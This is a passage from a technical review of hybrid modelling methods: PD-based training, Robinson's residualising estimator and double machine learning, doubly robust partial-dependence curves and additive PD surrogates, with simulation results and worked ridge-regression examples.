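The linear problem shows that a unique answer can still be wrong. Keeping the learned term as small as possible over the data means choosing b to minimise the average of (−0.5x₀ + x₁ − bx₀)². Apart from the noise, this is the same least-squares fit as in sequential training, so b is again 0.625. The penalty makes the formula fit as much of the function as it can, including the part of x₁'s effect that can be predicted from x₀.

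### The PD-based algorithm

*Knowledge-Guided Additive Modeling For Supervised Regression* (Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts, 2023) first described a method that fits the formula to PD values instead.

1. Fit a flexible model to y, using all the inputs.
2. Compute the model's PD at the value of x_S in each training row.
3. Fit the formula plus a constant to these PD values.
4. Subtract the current formula and constant from y, and refit the flexible model to the residuals.
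5. Compute the PD of this new model at the same values of x_S and add the current formula and constant.
6. Refit the formula plus a constant to the sum.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 a fixed number of times.
8. Refit the flexible model to the final residuals. The prediction is the formula plus the constant plus this model.

Step 3 is enough if the flexible model equals f and the inputs are disjoint, because the model's PD is then f_S plus a constant. In practice, the first model is imperfect and some effect of x_S remains in the residuals. Steps 4 to 6 use PD to look for that effect and add it to the formula. This is the main difference from unfiltered alternating training, where any effect of x_S that the learned term has absorbed stays there instead of returning to the formula.

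For a linear formula bx₀, step 6 amounts to adding the slope of the new PD to the current b. Suppose the first model understates the effect of x₀ and gives b = −0.4. The residuals then contain −0.1x₀ + x₁. If the next model again captures 80% of the remaining effect of x₀, its PD has a slope of −0.08, so b becomes −0.48. After another round, b is −0.496.

The algorithm needs no penalty to balance the two parts, while alternating training in its original form has three penalty weights to tune. However, the algorithm takes more computation. With 300 training rows, each PD step needs 300 × 300 = 90,000 predictions. Filtering is possible only in step 8, because a model without x_S as an input has a flat PD for x_S, which provides no information for fitting the formula.

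### Tests on simulated data

Claes and colleagues compared the methods using small neural networks, boosted trees from XGBoost and random forests. For the correlated linear problem, they drew 50 training cases, 50 validation cases and 600 test cases from −0.5x₀ + x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They repeated this for ten datasets. The table gives the average error in the coefficient of x₀, as a percentage of its true size.

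| Training method | Network | Boosting | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 224% | 224% | 224% |
| Alternating | 187% | 149% | 111% |
| Alternating, filtered | 16% | 25% | 45% |
| PD-based | 26% | 36% | 57% |

An error of 224% means the sequential estimate was about +0.62, almost exactly the biased value the theory predicts. The PD-based estimates were typically off by 0.13 with networks, 0.18 with boosting and 0.29 with forests. Some of this error must be sampling noise, since 50 cases are too few to separate two strongly correlated inputs well. The forests' larger error is consistent with their tendency to spread an effect over correlated inputs.

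Prediction error did not show which methods had estimated the coefficient badly. With networks and no filtering, sequential, alternating and PD-based training all had a prediction error of 0.30, close to the noise variance of 0.25. Yet only one of them estimated the coefficient fairly accurately, while the others' estimates had the wrong sign or a very large error.

Filtered alternating training had a smaller error than PD-based training with all three learners. It has to assume disjoint inputs when fitting the formula, but so does the proof behind the PD-based method. The PD-based method has an advantage if the analyst does not want to withhold x_S from the model.

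The other main test used the standard function with the term θ₀ sin(θ₁x₀x₁), a squared term and two linear terms, plus five inputs that had no effect. The sine term was the known formula, and θ₀ and θ₁ had to be estimated. Claes and colleagues drew ten sets of parameter values and used 300 training cases for each. In one version the inputs were independent, and in the other they were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 between each pair. The table gives the formula errors.

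| Training method | Independent, network | Independent, boosting | Independent, forest | Correlated, network | Correlated, boosting | Correlated, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Alternating | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Alternating, filtered | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| PD-based | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

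Correlation made sequential training much worse, as expected. With boosting, PD-based training had an error of 0.03 both with and without correlation, far lower than the other methods when inputs were correlated. With forests, it was less accurate than both filtered and unfiltered alternating training, with or without correlation. With networks, it was clearly more accurate than unfiltered alternating training when inputs were correlated, and about as accurate as filtered alternating training.

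The boosted trees may have done so well because their form matched that of the true function. Claes and colleagues limited them to two levels, so each path from root to leaf uses at most two inputs, and the model is a sum of terms in one or two inputs, as is the true function. The correlation of 0.4 may also have helped, because it leaves far fewer empty regions than the correlation of 0.9 at which Heiß and colleagues found large PD errors for tuned XGBoost. The result therefore does not show that boosting would recover the formula under strong correlation.

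All the hybrid methods predicted better than the same learner alone. In the correlated version, a forest alone had a prediction error of 6.70, compared with 3.06 to 3.78 for the unfiltered hybrids. But a more accurate formula did not always lead to better predictions. With networks, PD-based training had the smallest formula error of the unfiltered methods but the largest prediction error, 2.24 compared with 1.95 for alternating training. Claes and colleagues suspect overfitting, because their method trains the network to completion on each set of residuals, while alternating training updates it one epoch at a time.

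#### Small samples and overlapping inputs

The PD-based method needs enough data to fit the flexible model it starts from. When Claes and colleagues varied the sample size in the correlated version, PD-based training with networks did poorly at 30 training cases, because its formula was worse than those of the other hybrid methods and it lost the advantage in prediction that hybrids otherwise had over a network alone. With 60 cases its formula was competitive, and with larger samples it was the best. The weakness at 30 cases was milder with boosting. Sequential training works better with so little data because it first estimates only the formula's few parameters, and trains a flexible model afterwards.

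The method also has trouble when the known component and the learned term share an input. In the function 0.2x₀² + sin(1.5x₀) + x₁, with 0.2x₀² as the known component, the PD for x₀ also contains the sine. Claes and colleagues reported only prediction errors for this problem. With networks, withholding x₀ from the learned term raised the error from about 0.35 to between 0.54 and 0.59, because neither the formula nor a function of x₁ can represent the sine. In the correlated linear problem, where the two parts share no inputs, withholding the known component's input left the error of alternating and PD-based training with networks almost unchanged. A large increase in error after withholding an input is therefore a useful sign that the two parts share it, and this increase can be measured on real data. It is less informative for sequential training, whose error also rose in the linear problem,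 from 0.30 to 0.74, because the learned term could no longer compensate for the wrong coefficient.

### Power plants and concrete

One real dataset contains 9,568 hourly measurements of a power plant's electrical output, and the other contains the compressive strength of 1,030 concrete samples. Claes and colleagues had no physical formula for either, so they used a straight line in the input that a random forest ranked most important. They trained on 100 cases and standardised the outcome, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1 on typical cases.

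The formula helped little or not at all when the test cases resembled the training cases. Prediction errors were 0.07 to 0.10 for the power plant and 0.20 to 0.25 for concrete, with or without it. The errors with and without the formula differed when Claes and colleagues held out the quarter of cases with the lowest outcomes and trained on the rest.

| Training method | Power plant, network | Power plant, boosting | Power plant, forest | Concrete, network | Concrete, boosting | Concrete, forest |
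|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Sequential | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Alternating | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| PD-based | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Tree ensembles cannot predict far below the lowest outcomes in their training data, so a straight line that continues downwards improves their predictions a lot. PD-based training produced the largest improvement with every learner. These results support using the method to predict outside the training range, but they do not show that its slopes are correct, since nobody knows the true slopes or whether the function is additive.

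Claes and colleagues (2026) later compared the PD-based hybrid with joint training, using a more specific formula for concrete in which strength rises with the logarithm of age. They trained on samples up to 15 days old and tested on 706 older ones. Joint training predicted the older samples about as badly as a plain network. Its model contained a logarithmic term, but the PD of the whole model for age was not logarithmic outside the training range, so the learned term must have overridden the formula there. The PD-based hybrid predicted much better, and its PD stayed close to a logarithm. In a second dataset, the formula related the pH of lakes and rivers to the logarithm of their alkalinity. The whole-model PD of joint training was again unstable beyond the training range, and that of the PD-based hybrid was closer to the expected shape.

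The same comparison includes a non-additive case, the product 15x₀³cos(πx₀) · (x₁ − 1)²/2, with a correlation of 0.5 between the inputs. Both hybrids predicted only slightly better than a plain network. Step 3 still works in principle, because the PD of a product is proportional to the component. But after the analyst subtracts 0.75 times the component, the remainder is the component times [(x₁ − 1)²/2 − 0.75], so the learned term still has to model a strong interaction between x₀ and x₁.

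### Systems that change over time

Hybrid models are especially common for dynamical systems, where f gives the rate at which a system's state changes. The training data are trajectories, such as a pendulum's angle and speed at many moments. To train a network on them, a numerical solver uses the network's rates of change to compute a path from the starting state, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring that path closer to the observed one. Trees cannot be trained this way, so Claes and colleagues used only networks. They computed the PD by averaging the network's rates of change over the observed states.

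They simulated three systems. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe numbers of predators and prey, and the known formula described how predators affect the growth of the prey. For the damped pendulum, the formula described the pull of gravity. In the reaction–diffusion system, two chemicals spread across a surface and react, and the formula described the spreading. The table gives the formula errors, averaged over five random starts. The penalties come from the original joint and alternating methods.

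| Training method | Lotka–Volterra | Pendulum | Reaction–diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no penalty | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.000012 |
| Joint, with penalty | 0.0000012 | 0.0055 | 0.00055 |
| Alternating, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.000048 |
| Alternating, with penalties | 0.14 | 0.0059 | 0.0019 |
| PD-based | 0.0000001 | 0.000024 | 0.0016 |

On the first two systems, PD-based training produced by far the most accurate formula, except that joint training with a penalty was also nearly exact on Lotka–Volterra. That system is an easy test because the network has nothing to learn in the prey equation. If p and q are the logarithms of the numbers of prey and predators, this equation is p′ = α − βeᵠ. The known formula is −βeᵠ, and the constant that the method adds to it can account for α.

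The pendulum is more informative, because the network has to learn the friction. The formula depends only on the angle and the friction only on the speed, so they share no inputs. PD-based training also predicted the trajectories best of all the hybrid methods. The penalties in joint and alternating training made the formula far more accurate but worsened the predictions, which became less accurate than those of a network without a formula. Choosing the penalty by prediction error would therefore probably have made it too weak.

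The ranking reverses on the reaction–diffusion problem, where the formula error of PD-based training was about 140 times that of joint training without a penalty. Only alternating training with its penalties did slightly worse. Claes and colleagues attribute this to overlapping inputs, since both the spreading and the reactions depend on the same concentrations. If the PD holds the concentrations fixed, it includes the part of the reaction that depends on them, just as the PD for x₀ included the sine. Takeishi likewise describes the approach of Claes and colleagues as suited to formulas and learned terms that use distinct inputs. The explanation is plausible, but this test was also less careful than the others, because Claes and colleagues gave every method the same untuned settings to save computing time.

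### Whether the method works without independence

Claes and colleagues (2025) say that their method, unlike sequential and alternating training, is "sound" even if the inputs are not independent, because the recovery proof for sums does not require independence. That proof applies to the PD of f, but the algorithm computes the PD of a fitted model f̂, which can be biased when inputs are correlated. They acknowledge that the flexible model must capture the effect of x_S well. If it does not at first, they hope that repeated fitting will improve the estimates, because the formula has the right shape.

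We can examine that hope by considering what the algorithm does when the formula is already correct. The residuals then contain only f_C(x_C) and noise. The next update leaves the formula unchanged only if the model fitted to these residuals has a PD for x_S that is flat or contains nothing the formula can fit. Many learners don't meet this condition when inputs are correlated. For example, Hooker and Mentch's random forests gave a slope to a correlated input that had no effect, so they would move the formula away from the correct answer.

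#### A calculation with ridge regression

The ridge example from the discussion of regularisation bias can be used to calculate where the repeated updates end. This calculation is illustrative, not a published result. The true function is −0.5x₁ + x₂, the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is λ = 0.1 and the sample is very large. The known formula is bx₁, and the flexible model is ridge regression on both inputs.

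If the current estimate is b, the residuals follow (−0.5 − b)x₁ + x₂. With the weights calculated earlier, ridge regression gives x₁ a coefficient, and so a PD slope, of 0.725 times its own remaining effect plus 0.225 times the effect of x₂. The update is therefore

new b = b + 0.725(−0.5 − b) + 0.225.

Starting from b = 0, which corresponds to the first fit to y, the estimates are −0.138, −0.175, −0.186 and −0.189. They converge to the value at which the update adds nothing:

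0.725(−0.5 − b) + 0.225 = 0, so b = −0.5 + 0.225/0.725 = −0.19.

Repetition thus removes only a small part of the error. Even if b were set to the correct −0.5, the next update would add 0.225 and move it to −0.275.

The two terms in the update explain why. The term 0.725(−0.5 − b) represents x₁'s own effect. Ridge regression shrinks this effect, but whatever one round misses stays in the residuals, and later rounds add it to the formula, which has no penalty. If x₂ had no effect, b would converge to exactly −0.5. The term 0.225 is the part of x₂'s effect that ridge regression assigns to x₁. Because the formula contains only x₁, subtracting it from y leaves all of x₂'s effect in the residuals, and every refit assigns the same 0.225 to x₁.

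At the limit, the ridge model's coefficient for x₁ is zero, so the hybrid model is the same as a ridge regression that penalises only x₂. The penalty shrinks the coefficient of x₂ from 1 to 0.66. Because x₁ predicts x₂ with a slope of 0.9, this reduction of 0.34 raises b in the formula by 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.31.

For true coefficients β₁ and β₂ and a correlation ρ, the same calculation gives

b = β₁ + β₂ · ρλ/(1 − ρ² + λ).

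With no penalty, b is correct, but as the penalty grows it approaches β₁ + ρβ₂, the answer from sequential training. The table compares the estimates at λ = 0.1 with the true value of −0.5.

| Correlation | Sequential training | Formula fitted once to the PD | After repeated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

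Using the PD is much better than sequential training at moderate and high correlations, which matches the experiments. But at a correlation of 0.99, repeating the updates makes the estimate worse. In this linear case, repeated updates divide the slope from the first fit by the fraction of x₁'s own effect that ridge regression keeps, which is 0.725 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.52 at 0.99. They can make the slope steeper but never change its sign. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the answer is right, and an analyst who watches b settle over ten rounds might trust it too much.

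A weaker penalty reduces the error, and a larger sample may make it possible to use one. With λ = 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate converges to −0.455. Networks and trees have no such simple formula for the limit, and extrapolation adds errors that ridge regression does not have here. The size of the error will therefore differ, but fitting the known formula still cannot remove the effect of the remaining inputs from the residuals.

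Filtering does not solve this problem either. If alternating training used ridge regression on x₂ alone, with the same penalty, and updated b until it stopped changing, it would minimise the same penalised error as the PD-based method does in the limit, so b would also end at −0.19. In both cases the error arises because the penalty shrinks the coefficient of x₂. Takeishi mentions that Cohrs and colleagues proposed training certain hybrid models with double machine learning, which reduces such errors by also predicting the selected input from the remaining ones.

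## Removing the bias by residualising outcome and input

Repeated fitting to partial dependence (PD) values gave −0.19 instead of −0.5 in the ridge example, because the penalty shrank the effect of x₂ and the formula for x₁ included part of that effect. An older method from econometrics is much less sensitive to such shrinkage. It predicts both the outcome and the selected input from the remaining inputs, then relates the two sets of residuals.

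### Robinson's estimator

The method assumes a partly linear model,

y = θx_S + g(x_C) + noise,

where θ is an unknown number, g can have any shape and the noise averages zero at every combination of inputs. Let m(x_C) be the mean of x_S among cases with a given x_C, and ℓ(x_C) the mean of y among the same cases. Averaging the model over those cases gives

ℓ(x_C) = θm(x_C) + g(x_C),

and subtracting this from the model gives

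y − ℓ(x_C) = θ(x_S − m(x_C)) + noise.

The equation no longer contains the unknown g, and θ is the slope of a line through the origin. Robinson (1988) turned this equation into an estimator in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*.

1. Predict y from x_C.
2. Predict x_S from x_C.
3. Subtract each prediction from the observed value to get two residuals per row.
4. Multiply the two residuals in each row, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared x_S residuals.

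Robinson used kernel smoothers for the predictions and dropped rows in sparse regions of x_C. Under smoothness conditions, the error in the estimate of θ shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as if the form of g were known. Robinson described θ as the coefficient of the "surprise" in the selected input, the part that the remaining inputs cannot predict.

For −0.5x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, m is 0.9x₂ and ℓ is 0.55x₂. The function equals −0.5(x₁ − 0.9x₂) + 0.55x₂, so the surprise in x₁ has the correct coefficient, −0.5. Brenning's transformation made the opposite adjustment, removing x₁ from x₂, and so gave x₁ a slope of +0.4.

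Both predictions use only x_C, and the method evaluates them only at values of x_C that occur in the data, so it never requires a prediction for an unlikely pair of x_S and x_C. Instead of extrapolating to such pairs, it assumes that the effect of x_S is linear and separate from the rest.

### Why the two errors multiply

Real predictions are imperfect. Let v = x_S − m(x_C) be the true surprise, and let e_m and e_ℓ be the errors of the two predictions, m minus its estimate and ℓ minus its estimate. The residuals are then v + e_m for the input and θv + e_ℓ + noise for the outcome. Since v is uncorrelated with every function of x_C, the estimate from a large sample, with predictions trained on other rows, is

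(θE[v²] + E[e_m e_ℓ]) / (E[v²] + E[e_m²]),

and its error is

(E[e_m e_ℓ] − θE[e_m²]) / (E[v²] + E[e_m²]).

Each term in the numerator is a product of two prediction errors, so halving both errors cuts the bias to about a quarter. But the two predictions are not equally important. If the prediction of x_S is exact, the bias is zero however bad the prediction of y is. If the prediction of y is exact but the analyst does not adjust x₁ at all, the estimate in the example is −0.095.

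Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, contrast this with a simpler estimator that subtracts an estimate of g from y and regresses the rest on x_S itself. Its bias is proportional to the average of m(x_C) times the error in g, so it does not reduce the bias that comes from shrinking g. In their simulation, g was a smooth function of a few variables, but the simpler estimator with random forests still gave a badly biased estimate of θ. Residualising x_S as well removed nearly all the bias on the same data.

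In the ridge example, the PD-based algorithm ends at this simpler estimator, with the shrunken effect of x₂ as its estimate of g.

Chernozhukov and colleagues use the term Neyman orthogonality for the general property that small errors in the predictions have no first-order effect on the equation that determines θ. They call the combination of this property with sample splitting "double" or "debiased" machine learning. It works with any learner that predicts well enough, including forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

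### Cross-fitting and how good the predictions must be

A model trained on a row's outcome may fit some of that outcome's noise, so its errors are related to the noise and the derivation above fails. Cross-fitting prevents this by holding out each part of the data in turn, as in cross-validation, and computing that part's residuals with models trained on the rest. The final regression then uses the residuals from all the rows.

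Chernozhukov and colleagues show the danger of not splitting the data with an artificial predictor that equals the true g plus a tiny step towards each observed outcome. This predictor approaches g almost as fast as any estimator could, but without splitting, the bias in θ keeps growing relative to sampling error as the sample grows. Cross-fitting removed this bias completely in their simulation. In small samples the estimate can depend on the random split, so they recommend repeating the procedure with different splits and reporting the median.

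For the bias to become negligible next to sampling error, the typical error in m, multiplied by the sum of the typical errors in m and ℓ, must shrink faster than 1/√n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 cases, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so the predictions can be far less accurate than the estimate of θ.

These errors occur on real cases, so held-out data can show which learner predicts y or x_S best. With PD, the errors that matter may occur at combinations of input values for which no held-out data exist.

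### The ridge example again

The following numbers are an illustration calculated for this example, not a published result. As before, the true function is −0.5x₁ + x₂, the correlation is 0.9 and the sample is very large. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 now makes both predictions from x₂, and the penalty divides each coefficient by 1.1. The prediction of x₁ becomes 0.818x₂ instead of 0.9x₂, and that of y becomes 0.5x₂ instead of 0.55x₂. The errors are e_m = 0.082x₂ and e_ℓ = 0.05x₂, and the surprise has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the estimate is

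(−0.5 · 0.19 + 0.082 · 0.05) / (0.19 + 0.082²) = −0.46.

For true coefficients β₁ and β₂ and a correlation ρ, the same steps give

β₁ + β₂ · ρs²/(1 − ρ² + s²ρ²), with s = λ/(1 + λ).

The error of the residual-based estimate depends on the square of the penalty λ, whereas the error of repeated PD fitting is roughly proportional to λ when λ is small. At a correlation of 0.9, cutting λ to 0.01 reduces the error of the PD-based estimate from 0.31 to 0.045 and the error of the residual-based estimate from 0.038 to 0.0005.

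| Correlation | Repeated PD fitting | Residualising both (true value −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.19 | −0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | −0.21 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the estimate at least has the right sign, but more than half the effect is missing.

### From a slope to a curve

Often the effect of x_S is not a straight line, and the analyst wants the whole PD of the true function. Kennedy, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects*, estimate it by building a corrected outcome for each row and smoothing these values against x_S. For row i, with a = x_S,i, the corrected outcome is

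PD_f̂(a) + w_i · (y_i − f̂(a, x_C,i)), where w_i = p(a)/p(a | x_C,i).

The first term is the ordinary PD of the fitted model. The second is the model's error on that row, weighted by how common the value a is overall relative to how common it is among cases with the same x_C, so rows with unusual combinations get large weights. The analyst has to estimate both densities.

To see why this works, average the second term over the cases with x_S = a. Their remaining inputs have density p(x_C | a), and by Bayes' rule p(x_C | a) · p(a)/p(a | x_C) = p(x_C). The weights thus turn the conditional distribution into the marginal one, and the average is

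∫ (f(a, x_C) − f̂(a, x_C)) p(x_C) dx_C = PD_f(a) − PD_f̂(a).

This is exactly the error in the model's PD, so adding it gives the PD of f.

The ridge model from the earlier sections, −0.14x₁ + 0.61x₂, shows why the weights are needed. Its errors nearly cancel on real cases, so adding the unweighted residuals would change the slope on x₁ only from −0.14 to −0.15. The correct weights would bring it to −0.5.

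If f̂ equals f, the residuals average zero at every combination of inputs, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it approaches the true curve as long as either f̂ or the weights approach their true values. When both are imperfect, the bias depends on the product of their errors, as it does for a single slope. Robinson's version is not doubly robust, since an exact prediction of y could not make up for a bad prediction of x_S.

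#### Corrected values as training targets

Plain PD values depend on the observed outcomes only through f̂. Rows with the same x_S have the same PD value, and a formula can fit these values perfectly and still be wrong. Corrected values are much noisier and generally differ between rows with the same x_S, but their average at each x_S can be right even when f̂ is wrong.

An analyst could therefore fit a known formula to corrected values instead of PD values. Kennedy and colleagues note that earlier doubly robust methods did something similar, either assuming a formula for the curve or finding the formula's best approximation to it. Kennedy and colleagues contributed a method that estimates the curve's shape with a flexible smoother instead.

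They tested the method on simulated data with a binary outcome, four remaining inputs and 500 datasets per sample size. They gave each model either the correct form or a wrong one. The table shows results for samples of 10,000 cases, in percentage points and averaged along the curve. Typical error means root mean squared error.

| Which model was correct | PD, bias | PD, typical error | Doubly robust, bias | Doubly robust, typical error |
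|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.65 | 2.70 | 1.81 | 2.35 |
| Distribution of x_S only | 2.65 | 2.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Outcome only | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The correction helped a great deal when the outcome model was wrong, but made estimates somewhat less precise when that model was right. With only 100 cases, the plain PD had a smaller typical error than the corrected one (5.5 against 6.3 points) even when only the model for x_S was correct. The remaining inputs explained only about 3% of the variance of x_S, so this design tests the correction under a misspecified outcome model rather than under strong correlation.

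Later work uses the same construction for other targets. *A nonparametric doubly robust test for a continuous treatment effect* (2022) tests whether the curve is flat. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023) derives corrected outcomes for the PD of a treatment effect, which shows how the benefit of an operation varies with one patient characteristic.

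### Respiration and temperature

Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, applied residualising to hybrid scientific models. Their main example is the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem's organisms release, which a standard formula describes as

respiration = R_b(x_C) · Q₁₀^((T − 15)/10).

T is air temperature in Celsius, R_b is an unknown base rate that depends on season and weather, and Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration rises for every 10 degrees of warming. Taking logarithms gives a partly linear model in which g is log R_b, the selected input is (T − 15)/10, and θ is log Q₁₀.

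Cohrs and colleagues simulated respiration with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, using measured temperatures from a site in Neustift, Austria. They drew 100 datasets at each of several sample sizes. They then compared double machine learning, using forests or small neural networks as predictors, to the usual approach of training Q₁₀ and a network for R_b together by gradient descent.

When the network for R_b also had temperature as an input, joint training gave average Q₁₀ estimates between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size, even though Q₁₀ started close to its true value. More data did not help because the network can itself represent any exponential effect of temperature. Without temperature as an input to R_b, the estimates from all the methods approached 1.5, but those from double machine learning did so faster and with less spread.

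Regularisation widened the gap between joint training and double machine learning. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, joint training greatly overestimated Q₁₀ in small samples and improved only slowly. Double machine learning did about as well with dropout as without it. A penalty on the network's weights produced a similar pattern, as one would expect from the product of errors.

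On 4,331 real night-time measurements, double machine learning gave an average Q₁₀ of 1.41 with either kind of predictor. Joint training gave 1.32 without temperature in R_b and 2.82 with it. An earlier study reported values of about 1.41 ± 0.1 across ecosystems. This range supports the double machine learning estimates, but it also includes 1.32 and so excludes only 2.82.

After estimating Q₁₀, the analyst can hold it fixed and train a flexible model for the remainder on all the inputs, including temperature. Training this model then cannot change the estimate of Q₁₀.

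Cohrs and colleagues also let the slope vary with the weather, in a model that splits measured carbon exchange into photosynthesis and respiration at 36 sites. When compared with an established method, their photosynthesis estimates and those of a neural network both had an R² of 0.96. For respiration, their R² was 0.62 and the neural network's was 0.69. Nobody can observe the two flows separately at these sites, so these values measure agreement between methods rather than accuracy.

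#### Comparison with PD-based training

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between double machine learning and the PD-based training of Claes and colleagues. Takeishi discusses both but tests neither, because their assumptions do not fit the test problems, which include formulas nested inside networks. Takeishi instead favours parameters for which the loss stays low when the network's weights change slightly, reasoning that a correct formula leaves the network a simpler task. This method works with many model structures, but Takeishi acknowledges that it is not guaranteed to succeed without further assumptions.

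*Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025) addresses the same respiration problem and keeps temperature as an input to the base rate. It chooses among the many solutions by favouring linear and sparse functions, whereas Cohrs and colleagues rule out multiple solutions by assumption.

### Limits

#### Little variation left

The estimate of θ depends only on v, the part of x_S that the remaining inputs cannot predict. If the predictions are exact, the variance of the estimate is about σ²/(n · E[v²]), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Correlation therefore inflates this variance by the same factor as in ordinary least squares.

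As E[v²] shrinks, the bias grows faster than the standard error, because the bias is inversely proportional to E[v²] and the standard error to its square root. In the ridge illustration with 10,000 cases and noise of standard deviation 1, a correlation of 0.9 gives a standard error of about 0.02 and a bias of 0.04. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is 0.06 and the bias is 0.29, so a 95% confidence interval would almost never contain the true value.

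Saco (2025), in *Finite-Sample Failures and Condition-Number Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, found the same problem in simulations. In the worst designs, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Linear learners tended to give very wide intervals when little variation was left, while forests gave biased estimates with intervals that were too narrow. Saco proposes reporting 1/E[v²], estimated from the residuals, as a warning sign. The number depends on the units of x_S, so it is meaningful only after standardising the input.

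An estimate can also have a small standard error and still be wrong. *Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning* (2026) proves this for a related design that uses a third variable to isolate changes in the input. It describes an analysis in which forests gave near-zero estimates with small standard errors, while regularised linear learners agreed with conventional methods.

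Estimating a curve requires even more variation than estimating a slope. With jointly normal inputs and a correlation of 0.9, Kennedy and colleagues' weight is 0.27 for a row at (1, 1), 3.7 at (1, 0) and about 3,500 at (1, −1). A single row at (1, −1) could dominate the estimate near x₁ = 1. When the correlation exceeds about 0.71, the weights at any given x₁ have infinite variance.

#### Other formulas

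If the effect of x_S varies with x_C, Robinson's estimator returns an average slope that gives more weight to cases whose x_S is harder to predict from x_C. Suppose the slope is 1 in the half of the population where v has variance 1, and 3 in the half where v has variance 0.25. The PD has a slope of 2, but the estimator returns (1 · 1 + 0.25 · 3)/1.25 = 1.4.

A formula with several known terms, such as θ₁x_S + θ₂x_S², only requires the analyst to residualise each term and run a multiple regression. A formula h(x_S; θ) that is nonlinear in its parameters takes more work. The equation becomes

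y − ℓ(x_C) = h(x_S; θ) − E[h(x_S; θ) | x_C] + noise,

and the last expectation changes with θ, so each trial value needs a new prediction. Logarithms avoided this in the respiration example, but they would not help with a term such as θ₀ sin(θ₁x_S). Chernozhukov and colleagues extend their theory to nonlinear problems under additional conditions.

#### Missing combinations

Kennedy and colleagues' correction cannot compensate for a lack of overlap. If a value of x_S is impossible at some x_C, the weight would require division by zero, and the data contain no row to apply it to. Robinson's estimator can still cover such combinations by assuming a straight-line effect of x_S, as long as x_S varies for at least some values of x_C.

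If x₁ and x₂ are identical, exact predictions leave residuals of zero and θ is undefined. Regularised predictions can hide this by leaving non-zero residuals. With λ = 0.1, ridge regression leaves a residual of 9% of x₁ and 9% of y, and dividing the residual of y by that of x₁ gives θ = 0.5. This is the combined effect of the two inputs, although θ is supposed to be the effect of x₁ alone.

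## Surrogate models and training penalties built from partial dependence

Hybrid additive models and Robinson's estimator assume that the selected input contributes a separate term to the outcome. Without that assumption, modellers can still use partial dependence (PD) values to build a surrogate, a simpler model that reproduces a fitted model's predictions. They can also penalise a neural network during training when its PD departs from the shape an expert expects.

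### Adding up single-input curves

The simplest surrogate reads each input's PD curve at the observed value and adds up the readings. If cⱼ is the centred curve for input j, then

surrogate(x) = mean prediction + c₁(x₁) + … + c_p(x_p).

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if the inputs are independent, no other additive function is closer to the fitted model in mean squared error than the surrogate. Independence makes the PD equal to the conditional average, so the part of the model that the surrogate misses averages zero at every value of every input. That part is therefore uncorrelated with any function of a single input, and no change to the curves could capture it.

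The surrogate still reproduces an additive model exactly when the inputs are correlated. But if the model contains interactions, the surrogate can be poor even when every curve is exact. Two small calculations with standard normal inputs show this.

For the model x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, both PD curves are flat, so the surrogate predicts the same value for every case and explains none of the variance. The best additive function, the sum of the two parabolas that backfitting finds, explains 95%.

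For (x₁ − x₂)² with a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate varies far too much. Real cases have similar values of x₁ and x₂, so the model's predictions stay close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The surrogate adds the centred PD curves, x₁² − 1 and x₂² − 1, and their sum has a standard deviation of 2.7. The sum lacks the term −2x₁x₂, which nearly cancels the two squares in real cases. The surrogate's mean squared error is about 90 times that of a constant prediction.

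Selbæk and Hammer measured the problem in simulations with 2,000 cases and eight normally distributed inputs, all equally correlated with one another. The function combined single-input effects with products of two inputs. They fitted four kinds of model, including a support vector machine, which predicts from a case's similarity to training cases. The table shows what share of the variance in each model's predictions the surrogate explained on test cases when the correlation was 0.85. In the last column, each curve has its own multiplier, fitted by least squares.

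| Fitted model | Sum of PD curves | Sum with refitted multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.94 |

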